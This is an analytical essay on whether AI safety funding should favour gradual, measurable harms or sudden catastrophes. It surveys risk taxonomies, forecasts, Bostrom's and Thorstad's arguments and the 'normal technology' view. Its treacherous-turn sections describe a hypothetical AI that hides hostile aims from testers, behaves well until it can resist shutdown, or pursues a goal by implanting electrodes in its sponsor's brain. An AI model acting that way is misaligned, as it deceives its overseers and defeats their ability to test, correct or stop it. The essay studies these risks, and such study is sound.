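# Gradual, measurable AI harms versus sudden catastrophes: how to divide safety resources

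## What counts as gradual, sudden and measurable harm

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already harm people, and many researchers worry that more capable systems could do damage from which humanity would never recover. The two concerns differ partly in how fast the harm happens. A lending model that rejects qualified applicants does harm one decision at a time, over years, and an auditor who can see the decisions can measure that harm. An AI system that took over a country's power grid might do its damage within hours, with no earlier cases to learn from. *Gradual harm* is harm that builds up through many small effects over time, whether or not anyone measures it. A *sudden catastrophe* is a very large harm that unfolds too fast for anyone to correct while it happens.

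Charitable funders, AI laboratories and government regulators have fixed budgets, so they have to choose between work on gradual harm and work on sudden catastrophe. A researcher who spends the year auditing hiring software cannot spend it checking whether a new model deceives its testers. Funders are drawn towards work on gradual harm because they can count the results, such as a fall in complaints, and take some credit. If they spend the money on preventing a sudden catastrophe, a year without one does not tell them whether the money worked or the danger never existed.

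### Tempo, observability and severity

AI harms differ in three separate properties. Tempo is how fast a harm unfolds compared with the time people need to respond. Observability is whether anyone measures the harm or the events that lead up to it. Severity is how large the harm is and whether society can recover. The usual contrast between gradual, measurable, recoverable harms and sudden, unrecorded, irreversible ones treats these properties as one.

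Some existing classifications already separate these properties. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes one that lists timeframe, quantifiability and reversibility as separate dimensions of harm. It also notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats high velocity and difficulty of reversal as different features of a risk. Everyday language and some official definitions are looser. The United Nations office for disaster risk (UNDRR), in its *Sendai Framework Terminology on Disaster Risk Reduction*, defines a sudden-onset disaster as one caused by an event that "emerges quickly or unexpectedly", such as an earthquake or a chemical explosion. This definition groups speed with surprise, although a hurricane that forecasters have tracked for a week is quick but expected. The same glossary classes epidemic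 disease as slow-onset, along with drought and sea-level rise, even though epidemics can spread quickly, as COVID-19 did in the spring of 2020.

Severity is measured separately from speed. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) ranks risks from individual and local harms, through catastrophic risks, which affect roughly a tenth of the world's population but allow eventual recovery, to existential risks, from which humanity could never regain its full potential. Chin defines "catastrophic" as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. A tenth of the world is about 800 million people, so the size of a "catastrophic" harm depends heavily on the definition used.

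AI examples show how freely the properties combine.

*Gradual and counted.* The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, held over 1,000 cases when Grey and Segerie wrote. They include crashes of self-driving cars, biased hiring and leaks of personal data. Each crash is sudden, but the harm from many crashes accumulates gradually. Because the database counts reports, an increase in cases may reflect more harm or only more reporting.

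*Gradual and uncounted.* Grey and Segerie also describe enfeeblement, in which people come to depend on AI for mental work they used to do themselves, and epistemic erosion, in which AI-generated content makes truth harder to tell from fiction. A profession can gradually lose the ability to check its own software without any single event that someone would report. Once nearly everyone uses AI, researchers also have few non-users to compare with users.

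Some sudden harms have visible precursors. In the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, the leading US stock indices plunged and rebounded in less than half an hour, and almost $1 trillion of market value disappeared along the way. High-speed trading algorithms, much simpler than today's AI, had amplified one very large sell order. The collapse took minutes, but Chin points out that the move to automated trading had taken years and that anyone could have followed it. Still, knowing that machines do much of the trading is not enough to predict when they will fail. The harm from the crash was largely recoverable, so a sudden harm is not necessarily permanent.

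The standard example of sudden harm without precursors is the hypothetical "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well throughout training and testing and shows different priorities only once it can act on them. Chin compares an AI takeover that gives few detectable signs with the Chilean coup of September 1973. President Salvador Allende's coalition had raised its vote from 36 percent in 1970 to 44 percent in March 1973, six months before the army overthrew the government, so the most public indicator of the government's strength was improving. The analogy shows that a takeover with little warning can happen among humans, but it isn't evidence of how likely one is with AI. Chin concedes that arguments for a sudden takeover typically leave out the concrete physical steps.

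Gradual harm can also be severe or irreversible. Data centre emissions build up without a single event triggering the damage, and engineers can estimate them, but the warming they contribute to may be very hard to undo. According to *Overcoming barriers to proactive response in slow-onset disasters*, people often ignore slow hazards until they become emergencies, and by then some of the effects are irreversible. This happens even though slow disasters are in theory easier to manage than fast ones.

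### Jumps in capability, in harm and in knowledge

Arguments about sudden catastrophe rely heavily on the word *discontinuity*, which means a jump much larger than the earlier trend would predict. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of past technologies by a research group that works on AI forecasting, measures such jumps in years of earlier progress. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year. If a new invention takes it to 800 today, it has gained 200 units in five years. That gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate, so the invention came 95 years early.

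Whether a change counts as sudden depends on what is measured, and a capability can jump while the outcome that matters to the public stays on its earlier trend. By this method, nuclear weapons were a jump of about 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate in energy released per weight of explosive, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in energy per dollar. Penicillin did not produce a jump of even ten years in the trend of US deaths from syphilis.

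A harm can also arrive suddenly when the technology behind it changes gradually. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) uses systems analysis, the study of how interacting parts produce effects that none of them produces alone, to explain how gradual change can end in an abrupt transition. A glass under rising pressure, for example, holds and then shatters. Similarly, the failure of one power station can spread through a whole electrical grid, even if no part of the grid had changed much that day.

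A gradual change can also look sudden because observers learn of it all at once. In AI Impacts' data on cotton gins, inventions of 1747 and 1788 each look like a leap of over a thousand years of progress, but the researchers suspect that they simply don't know about earlier machines. An AI laboratory would make a similar mistake if it tested for a dangerous skill for the first time this year, found it, and concluded that the skill was new, when the skill might have grown steadily over the last four models.

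Jumps in knowledge, capability and harm need different remedies. More frequent testing makes jumps in knowledge smaller. It helps much less with a true jump in capability, because a test of the previous model would not have found the capability. A jump in harm may require changes to the power grid or the stock exchange rather than to the AI model.

A discontinuity is also different from fast progress. An AI skill that doubles every four months may follow its trend exactly and still advance too fast for a legislature that needs two years to pass a law.

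### Warning shots, near misses and indicators

A *near miss* is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, such as a brick falling from scaffolding onto an empty pavement. According to *A near miss*, a University of Utah workplace safety notice, warnings or near misses came before most serious accidents. That may well be right, but it starts from the accidents and so leaves out the near misses that no accident followed.

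A *warning shot* is an event short of catastrophe that makes a larger future danger evident to people who can act. An example is a pan fire that blackens the kitchen ceiling and prompts the family to buy a smoke alarm. A near miss is defined by what physically happened, and it becomes a warning shot only if such people notice it and recognize the larger danger. *Warning shot*, a wiki entry on the effective altruism community's EA Forum, instead reserves the term for a global catastrophe that lowers existential risk by alarming people. It calls any event that raises concern a "warning sign", though it notes that people sometimes use the two terms as synonyms. A policymaker who proposes to wait for a warning shot in the wiki's sense is therefore proposing to wait for a global catastrophe that kills many people.

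An indicator is a routine measurement. A *lagging indicator* counts harm that has already happened, such as last year's road deaths. A *leading indicator* changes before the harm it is meant to predict, such as the thickness of a car's brake pads. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, recommends using leading indicators to drive change and lagging ones to measure whether the change worked. Brake pad thickness is a useful indicator because many cars with worn pads have crashed, but there is no such record to support a leading indicator for something that has never happened.

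AI law relies mostly on lagging indicators. OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) separates "AI incidents", which are actual harms, from "AI hazards", which are potential dangers, but reporting duties mainly cover incidents. According to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026), both the EU's AI Act and SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, in most cases require a developer to report only after harm has occurred. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that let whoever holds them run the model, becomes a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The developer can see the theft but usually not what the thieves do next. By contrast, the World Health Organization's rules require a country to report even a single case of smallpox.

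### What there is to divide, and how fast it moves

Funders can move money, the obvious resource, fairly quickly, often within a grant cycle, but it can only pay for work that somebody is able to do. Laboratories can reassign computing time, the hours on specialised processors that large experiments need, even faster, within a day, though outside researchers have to ask for it. Test slots are the limited openings in which evaluators can examine a model before its release. Evaluators can easily swap one finished test for another, but a test for a new kind of danger may take months to build, and developers seldom delay a release for one.

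Researchers are slow to move between fields because they have specialised skills and work with people they know. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers from twelve conferences. They used keywords to sort researchers into "safety", which covers loss of control and extreme risk, and "ethics", which covers bias and other present harms. Some 83 percent of collaborations stayed within one field, and 5 percent of papers accounted for more than 85 percent of the connections between the two. By the same keyword measure, about half of the researchers with two or more papers had worked in both fields, so researchers may change topics more readily than they change colleagues. Even so, doubling a budget overnight probably would not double the number of competent people working on the problem.

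Political attention is the most erratic resource. It can arrive within days of a crisis and fade almost as fast. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, a 2026 essay that argues against waiting for such events, observes that crises create opportunities for new policy, but that the policies adopted tend to be ones that are already drafted and look easy. If that is right, someone has to do the slow work of drafting before a crisis.

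How quickly each resource can be deployed determines what has to be in place beforehand. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends that governments tie security policy to demonstrations of capability, and labour policy to observable effects such as displacement and falling wages, because job losses can be measured while there is still time to respond. But the report also warns that displacement could be too sudden and widespread for retraining to be enough. Responding to a harm classified as gradual would then require money and staff that had not been set aside.

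### The older quarrel over present harms and existential risk

For years, much of this argument was a dispute between people who work on "present harms" and people who work on "existential risk". *Measuring the Machine* (2026) calls them the AI-Ethics and AI-Safety communities and reports that their dispute continues, with public wagers and personal confrontations. According to Roytburg and Miller, the main complaint against the safety camp is the "distraction argument", that concern with improbable disasters draws talent, funding and attention away from harms that already fall on marginalised people. The main complaint against the ethics camp, they say, is that calls for justice are often too general for an engineer to build into a model.

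The distinction between present and existential risks is different from the one between gradual and sudden harms. Kasirzadeh notes that writers usually separate present from existential risks by scope and by whether society can recover, not by speed. When the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in 2023 that the concerns of Timnit Gebru, a prominent researcher on AI ethics, were not "existentially serious", he was comparing severity. Existential risk can also build slowly. Kasirzadeh distinguishes *decisive risk*, existential risk from one abrupt, large-scale event, from *accumulative risk*, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a trigger causes collapse. Many present harms are sudden, such as fatal crashes of self-driving cars.

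The dispute over tempo is mostly about prediction, whereas the older dispute is partly about values and allegiances, including whose suffering comes first and whether to accept longtermism, which gives great weight to future generations. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of where experts' arguments on AI risk diverge, found that the existential-risk debate was mainly about causes and forecasts, and much less about which outcomes people want. One of the root disagreements it identified was whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace. People who fully agree about whose suffering comes first can still disagree about that.

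## The case for putting sudden catastrophe first

People who would put sudden catastrophe first argue that some AI failures would leave nobody able to learn from them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early version of this argument in *Existential Risks* (2002), and Toby Ord, also a philosopher, developed it in *The Precipice* (2020). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) take it furthest in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which calls for a worldwide ban on advanced AI. MIRI's governance researchers also want a global halt.

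These writers differ on a good deal, but the case for priority has four steps:

1. Some AI failures would be permanent.
2. Trial and error does not work for permanent failures.
3. Visible harms attract correction from markets, courts and the press, while unprecedented harms do not.
4. The next dollar or researcher should therefore go to preventing unprecedented, permanent failures.

The conclusion is about where additional resources should go. Someone who accepts it might still want audits of hiring software to continue, and argue only that one more researcher would achieve more by working on preventing sudden catastrophes.

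### Failures that allow no second attempt

Societies learned to manage car crashes, epidemics and industrial accidents by living through many of them. Bostrom argues that this cannot work for existential risks, so people would have to foresee the danger and pay for prevention before anything had gone wrong. Before the first atomic bomb test, for example, some people worried that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. We now know that this was physically impossible, but setting off a bomb would not have been a safe way to find out.

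The case for putting sudden catastrophe first depends on the harm being permanent rather than fast. Bostrom's list of existential risks includes "whimpers", in which a civilization gradually and irrevocably loses the things people value. If permanence is the reason for priority, these slow losses deserve priority too. Speed adds to the danger because it removes the chance to intervene partway through.

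Critics can also ask whether an AI failure would be permanent. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), an argument for extinction has to show that a dangerous process would have serious real-world effects, spread widely, defeat attempts to stop it, cause civilization-scale damage, and then prevent recovery. Evidence for one step is not evidence for the next. People live in many places and in different circumstances, so even an unprecedented global disaster would not necessarily kill everyone.

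A defender can reply that the steps are not independent. Unlike an earthquake, a highly capable AI system might have reason to seek out survivors if they could still interfere with its plans. A system that could defeat attempts to stop it would probably also be good at preventing recovery. This reply assumes a very high level of capability. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged the systems of its day incapable of causing humanity to lose control.

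### The treacherous turn

Learning from the small failures of weak AI systems may not enable developers to avoid the large failures of strong ones. One reason is what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn, in which a system cooperates only until it is strong enough to get its way.

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, tells a story about how accurate safety data could mislead careful people. Driverless cars and military drones cause some accidents at first, but fewer as their software gets smarter. The public concludes from this record that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then build a much more general system and test it in a sandbox, cut off from the outside world. Its behavior improves as they make it more intelligent, so they let it out, and it turns on them. The data were accurate, but they came from systems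 too weak to gain anything by misbehaving.

An AI agent's incentives change as it becomes more capable. The Alignment Forum's entry *Treacherous Turn* explains that a weak agent does best by cooperating and trading with others, and may want to seem friendly because its operators can still shut it down. Past some level of capability, it can take what it wants by force and resist the shutdown. Below that level, a friendly system and a hostile one would behave in much the same way.

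Suppose a tester thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that a new system is hiding hostile aims. A safe system passes every test, but so does a hostile one that behaves well while it is too weak to win, so after a thousand clean tests the tester should still think the chance is one in ten.

The result is very different if hiding is difficult. If a hostile system had a one in a hundred chance of giving itself away in each test, independently of the others, it would almost certainly do so at least once in a thousand tests. A clean record would then lower the tester's estimate of the chance that the system is hostile to about one in 200,000. So a clean record is weak evidence only if systems become skilled at hiding their aims about as soon as they have aims worth hiding. If the skill develops slowly, some weaker system should try to hide its aims, do it badly and get caught. Axios points to recent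 cases of AI agents acting maliciously on their own, which suggest that bad behaviour is possible and that current systems do not always hide it.

Bostrom describes another version that involves no deceit at first. Suppose developers give a system the goal of making the project's sponsor happy. For a long time, the system can do that only by being helpful and making money. Then it becomes capable enough to implant electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain, which achieves the goal more reliably. The earlier system had no hidden plans, so testers looking for them would have found nothing.

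### Harms that others will correct

When a self-driving car injures someone, the victim can sue and journalists can report the crash. The company may lose customers and pay damages, so it has a reason to fix the software even if no charity funds safety work. After an extinction, there would be no courts or customers to punish anyone. Bostrom adds that protection from existential risk is a global public good. Everybody benefits from it whether or not they paid, so markets tend to supply too little. People may also find it hard to take a disaster seriously when they have never seen one like it.

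This step is the weakest of the four. Many present harms are hard to see. For example, a rejected loan applicant may never learn that software made the decision. Governments also sometimes act before harm occurs. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. In June 2026, shortly after the survey closed, the US government used export controls to suspend foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models that had already been released.

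Neglect is also not enough to show that the next dollar would do any good. Somebody has to know how to spend it, and safety research can backfire. The philosopher David Thorstad notes in *High risk, low reward* that leading writers on existential risk oppose research into deflecting asteroids, because the same technology could send one towards Earth.

### How likely a catastrophe is

Many of the people most worried about sudden AI catastrophe think it is likely, although critics often describe it as a low-probability, high-impact risk. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) write for MIRI's governance team that loss of control is the "default" outcome if companies soon build superintelligence, which they define as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all strategically relevant activities. They think this would probably end in human extinction. Yudkowsky and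 Soares regard doom as almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence.

Other estimates are much lower but still far from negligible. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records). It asked for the chance that, within five years, AI would directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population. Respondents answered for a slow scenario, in which AI is only a capable assistant to human workers by 2030, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by then. The table gives the median expert's answers.

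| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the rapid scenario, the median expert thought AI accounted for about two-thirds of the risk of a catastrophe on this scale, compared with roughly 30% in the slow scenario. The priority AI catastrophe deserves therefore depends heavily on how fast AI is advancing.

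These numbers measure something slightly different from the risk at issue here. The death of a tenth of humanity would be horrific, but it is not extinction, and a five-year window includes disasters that unfold over years. The numbers also leave out permanent loss of control in which few people die. The same experts thought smaller disasters were far more likely. Their median estimate was a 62% chance that, by 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage.

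Two older or less formal estimates are also widely cited. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its 2023 survey of AI researchers reports medians of 5% or 10% for human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Respondents were randomly given one of three versions of the question, and the medians barely changed with the wording. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* still objected to how the survey framed its questions. Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance of doom at 10–20%, but Axios quotes him telling CNN that anybody who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

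Hinton's remark is fair. Insurers can estimate the risk of house fires from past fires, but no AI system has ever wiped out a civilization, so there is no base rate for that risk. Agreement between experts doesn't make up for the missing data, since they may all be relying on the same arguments. *red teaming existential risk from ai*, an essay on the EA Forum, concludes that people should dismiss long-range forecasts held with low confidence and deal with harms they can observe.

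A funder who ignores the forecasts still has to set a budget, and a budget of zero makes sense only if the risk is close to zero or nobody can reduce it. Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), argues that a risk can be hard to quantify without being negligible. He compares such a risk to a cave that may or may not contain a hungry lion. He also points out that a reassuring analysis may be wrong. Suppose a study puts the chance of disaster at one in a million but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious error, in which case the chance of disaster is one in ten. The possibility of error alone then contributes a risk of one in 10,000, a hundred times the study's own figure.

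The same reasoning should make pessimists less confident. If Yudkowsky and Soares have made a serious error, the true risk is probably lower than they think. Uncertainty about the arguments moves both very low and very high estimates towards the middle. That is a reason to take a risk of several percent seriously, but it gives little support to near-certainty about catastrophe.

### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

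Bostrom's 2013 paper also contains the calculation that critics like least. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, at least 10^16 people could still live. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then save 100 million lives, on average across the possible outcomes.

With numbers like these, almost any project can look better than curing a disease. Nobody can measure a change in risk that small, so the calculation gives the same result for a useful research programme and a useless one whose staff claim the same effect. It could also justify great sacrifices by people alive now. Bostrom proposes that altruists should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, but he calls this a rule of thumb and accepts that other moral aims count. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay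 to Prevent Catastrophes?*, agree that the argument from future generations "overshoots" and say that democratic governments cannot base policy on it.

This objection applies to arguments that rely on enormous stakes to offset a tiny probability, not to people who think the danger is likely. If the risk of catastrophe by 2050 is 5%, as the median expert thought in the rapid scenario, nobody needs to invoke 10^16 future lives to justify working on it. People buy insurance against much less probable events.

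### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad raises a different objection to the calculation. The enormous future has value only if humanity survives to enjoy it, and high risk makes that less likely. Even very low risks add up over long periods. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, summarising the argument, calculates that a 0.001% chance of extinction every thousand years leaves only about a 0.005% chance of surviving for a billion years.

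In Thorstad's simplest model, every century of human life has the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. An intervention cuts the risk in this century alone by a fraction *f*.

If humanity gets through this century, it gains the value of the century and a chance at later ones. These add up to *v*/*r* in expectation. At a risk of 20% per century, that is only five centuries' worth. The intervention raises the chance of getting through by *f* × *r*. Multiplying the two gives

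*f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *f* × *v*

and the level of risk cancels out. Cutting a 20% risk to 18% is worth a tenth of a century of human life, and so is cutting a 2% risk to 1.8%.

The result is worse for pessimists if we compare cuts of equal absolute size. Cutting risk by one percentage point is worth half a century when the starting risk is 2%, but only a twentieth of a century when it is 20%. Preventing an AI catastrophe in 2040 achieves less if an engineered pandemic is likely to kill everyone in 2090 anyway. So the more dangerous people believe the world is, the weaker their case that making it slightly safer has astronomical value.

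Thorstad says the best way out is to argue that humanity is passing through a short "time of perils", after which risk will become very low. Suppose the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.01% per century afterwards. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 160 centuries of human life. If the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, the figure drops to 27, and at fifty centuries it is back to a tenth of one century. Thorstad compares someone who faces a 20% daily risk of death for a weekend with someone who faces it for a year. The first person should spend heavily on staying alive, but the second will almost certainly die whatever happens and would do better to enjoy the time left.

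Thorstad doubts that the dangerous period will be short. Others have suggested that it will end because humanity will become wiser, richer societies will spend more on safety, or people will settle other planets. He finds none of these reasons sufficient. A colony on Mars, for example, would offer little protection against a superintelligent machine that had already taken over Earth.

There are several replies. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it is overconfident to be nearly sure that humanity will last a billion years, or nearly sure that it won't. A funder also doesn't have to be sure that the time of perils will be short. If the two-century version above has only a 1% chance of being right and the simple model has the other 99%, the one-tenth cut is worth about 1.7 centuries, 17 times as much as under the simple model alone. This reply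 partly brings back the earlier problem, because most of the value again comes from an unlikely scenario.

A more specific reply for AI comes from Bostrom and others, who think that a well-designed superintelligence could bring the other risks under control, so surviving the arrival of AI would itself end the time of perils. Thorstad mentions this argument in a footnote but sets it aside as too complicated for the paper. The objection is therefore least complete for AI, the subject where people use the astronomical argument most.

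Thorstad's argument still allows work on existential risk to have great value, since a tenth of a century of human life means ten years of life for billions of people. Thorstad disputes that the value is astronomical, but grants that some of this work may be worth its cost for the benefits to people alive today alone.

### Counting only people alive today

The case for preventing catastrophes does not depend on counting future generations. Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which governments already use for road safety and medicine, supports spending much more on prevention. In the expert survey, a 5% chance of losing at least 800 million people, a tenth of the world's population, means at least 40 million expected deaths by 2050. Even the 1% chance in the slow scenario means at least 8 million. These figures depend on the accuracy of the forecasts, and a funder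 would still need to know how much of the risk its money could remove.

Leaving out future people can weaken the case for stopping AI development, even if the risk of extinction is high. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease. Everyone alive today will die without new medicine, and superintelligence might provide it. Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left, and that success would raise this to 1,400 by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Under these assumptions, building superintelligence immediately would increase average life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone is below about 97%.

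This model is deliberately simple. Later versions let developers wait while safety research reduces the risk, and in most of them the best delay is still only a few years. The longest delays are best when the starting risk is very high and safety research progresses slowly. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, calls the position abhorrent. The 97% figure is also an average, so relying on it would mean accepting a gamble that most people expected to lose, even if they had not agreed to take part.

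Even so, Bostrom's model gives a strong reason to fund safety research. If success means 1,400 more years of life, each percentage point taken off the risk adds 14 years to everyone's life expectancy. But the model weighs against a long wait, whereas Barnett and Scher want a global halt that could last for decades. They accept that governments are not ready to agree to one, so for now they mainly ask for an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down dangerous AI projects worldwide. Governments could build it before deciding whether to use it.

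## The case for putting measured harms first

Many researchers and advocates would spend the next dollar on harms AI is already causing. *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), from the think tank Brookings, accepts that highly capable AI could pose extreme risks but argues that more urgent harms should come first, especially while researchers are short of resources. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, discussed in the essay *Big bang, low bar*, told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday".

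### Victims who already exist

The simplest argument is that some people are already being harmed and need help now. Epic, a US maker of hospital record systems, built a tool to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms, according to *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor.

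Measuring the failure helped people find its cause. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. This was an excellent clue in old records, because doctors who suspected sepsis had treated it, but on the ward it came too late to be useful.

When a harm is measured, funders can also find out whether their money is reducing it. Suppose a hospital sees 300 sepsis cases a month and its software misses 200 of them. If a new version misses only 100, staff will know within weeks. By contrast, suppose a research programme might halve the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe, from 1% to 0.5%. The chance of a decade without a catastrophe is 95% if the programme works and 90% if it does nothing. A funder who began with even odds that the programme works should be only about 51% confident after ten years without a catastrophe.

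A useless programme can continue for a long time if nobody can tell it is failing, so money for preventing unprecedented disasters may do less good than its sponsors expect. Still, better feedback doesn't make a cause more important, and a funder who paid only for measurable results would skip most basic research.

People who put catastrophe first reply that markets and courts already correct visible harms. Narayanan and Kapoor's examples support this for self-driving cars but not for social media. The cautious Waymo pulled ahead of Cruise, which lost its licence. On social media, however, it is very hard to show that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm, and regulators have been slow to act. Extra money would probably achieve more on social media harms than on car crashes. This complicates the case for putting measured harms first, because companies often already have good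 reasons to fix the harms that are easiest to measure and blame on someone.

### How much anyone has counted

Researchers have measured present harms less thoroughly than the phrase "measured harms" suggests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science for governments, finds many documented cases of AI-assisted scams, fraud, blackmail and sexual images made without consent, but only limited systematic data on how common or severe these harms are. Victims of a phone scam, like rejected loan applicants, may not know that software was involved.

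The existing figures measure different things. The sepsis figure compares the tool's alerts with the patients who had sepsis. It isn't a count of deaths or injuries, since doctors may have spotted many of the cases the tool missed. The AI Incident Database covers only failures that reached the news.

Labour statistics cover far more people but make it harder to identify the effect of AI. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) cites the writer Derek Thompson, who found unemployment below 5% and rising employment and wages even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to automation. The unemployment rate counts people who are out of work and looking for it, whatever the reason. It can stay low while a small occupation collapses, and the 2025 essay reports substantial job losses among copywriters and translators.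 A funder who looked only at the national rate would conclude that there was little harm to prevent.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that ordinary institutions will have time to manage AI. They call AI a "normal" technology, meaning that it is comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect very large effects, but over decades. A laboratory breakthrough has little effect on the economy until companies turn it into products, people start using them and organizations change how they work. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and working methods to benefit from it.

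Adoption figures can exaggerate the speed of change. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but that use came to only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. These numbers are old. Bengio and colleagues report that people have taken up AI faster than they took up personal computers, but Narayanan and Kapoor object that such comparisons don't account for how intensively people use each technology or how much more a computer cost.

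If most harm comes from using AI rather than developing it, slow adoption gives companies and regulators time to notice failures. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organizations to try a system on minor jobs before trusting it with major ones. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave it control of something important.

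A system planning a treacherous turn, however, would behave perfectly in the shop. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a system's internals, use other AI to detect deception and rely on outside safeguards such as financial controls. These defences are much more convincing against a system of roughly human ability than against one that far surpasses its overseers. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent, so they see less need to plan for such a system.

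Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish between two kinds of uncertainty. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further observations settled the matter. The risk of nuclear war is different, because it depends on events that haven't happened yet. In their view, catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system acts against its makers' intentions on a disastrous scale, is like the asteroid. The true risk may be zero, so they want governments to pay for research that would reduce the uncertainty and to avoid drastic measures.

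The comparison is less reassuring if the decisive evidence appears only when the danger does. Astronomers had seven years to watch YR4, and nobody knows whether there will be a similar amount of time to gather evidence before an AI catastrophe.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that if AI is a normal technology, catastrophes are far less important than entrenched discrimination, growing inequality, concentrated power and the decline of the free press. Few of these harms are easy to count, so Narayanan and Kapoor's position is not quite the same as putting measured harms first. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they said they would concentrate on AI's medium-term future rather than its present-day effects.

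They have since said what would make their framework fail. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) said that it holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that improves AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced in November 2026 a nonprofit research organization, STABL, that will measure progress towards recursive self-improvement as well as specific benefits and harms. In the team's first tests, expert reviewers rejected research papers written by AI agents. The team plans to repeat the tests regularly with better models.

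### Rules that could backfire

Measures to contain a superintelligence could make more ordinary AI harms worse. *AI as Normal Technology* criticises nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for example by licensing developers or banning models that anyone can download. If only a few companies are allowed to build advanced models, they gain market power, and only their researchers get the deep access that safety work needs. Thousands of products might then share the flaws of one model. Similarly, computer worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows.

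Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that governments could enforce such limits. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. In a 2026 essay, the two argue that AI has no comparable bottleneck and that downloadable models are only months behind the best ones. To keep dangerous capabilities scarce, a government would have to add more and more restrictions, perhaps eventually on what researchers could publish. The US government once tried to restrict encryption software because it might help criminals, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. It later rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

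A delay of a few months could still be valuable. Even according to the same essay, voluntary testing before release could give defenders time to prepare if done well. An argument against licences also doesn't justify moving researchers away from catastrophic risk, since a funder could oppose every restriction on AI models and still pay for work on detecting deception. The law review site Jotwell points out that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not extend to laws on current harms, such as deepfakes and misinformation, so legislators who accept it could still regulate those.

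### Defences that don't depend on the forecast

Narayanan and Kapoor propose resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, as an alternative to restrictions. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email cannot distinguish marketing from phishing, which tricks people into handing over passwords or money. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training can stop a phishing attack whoever wrote the message. Similarly, better screening of orders for synthetic DNA would obstruct a terrorist with or without help from AI.

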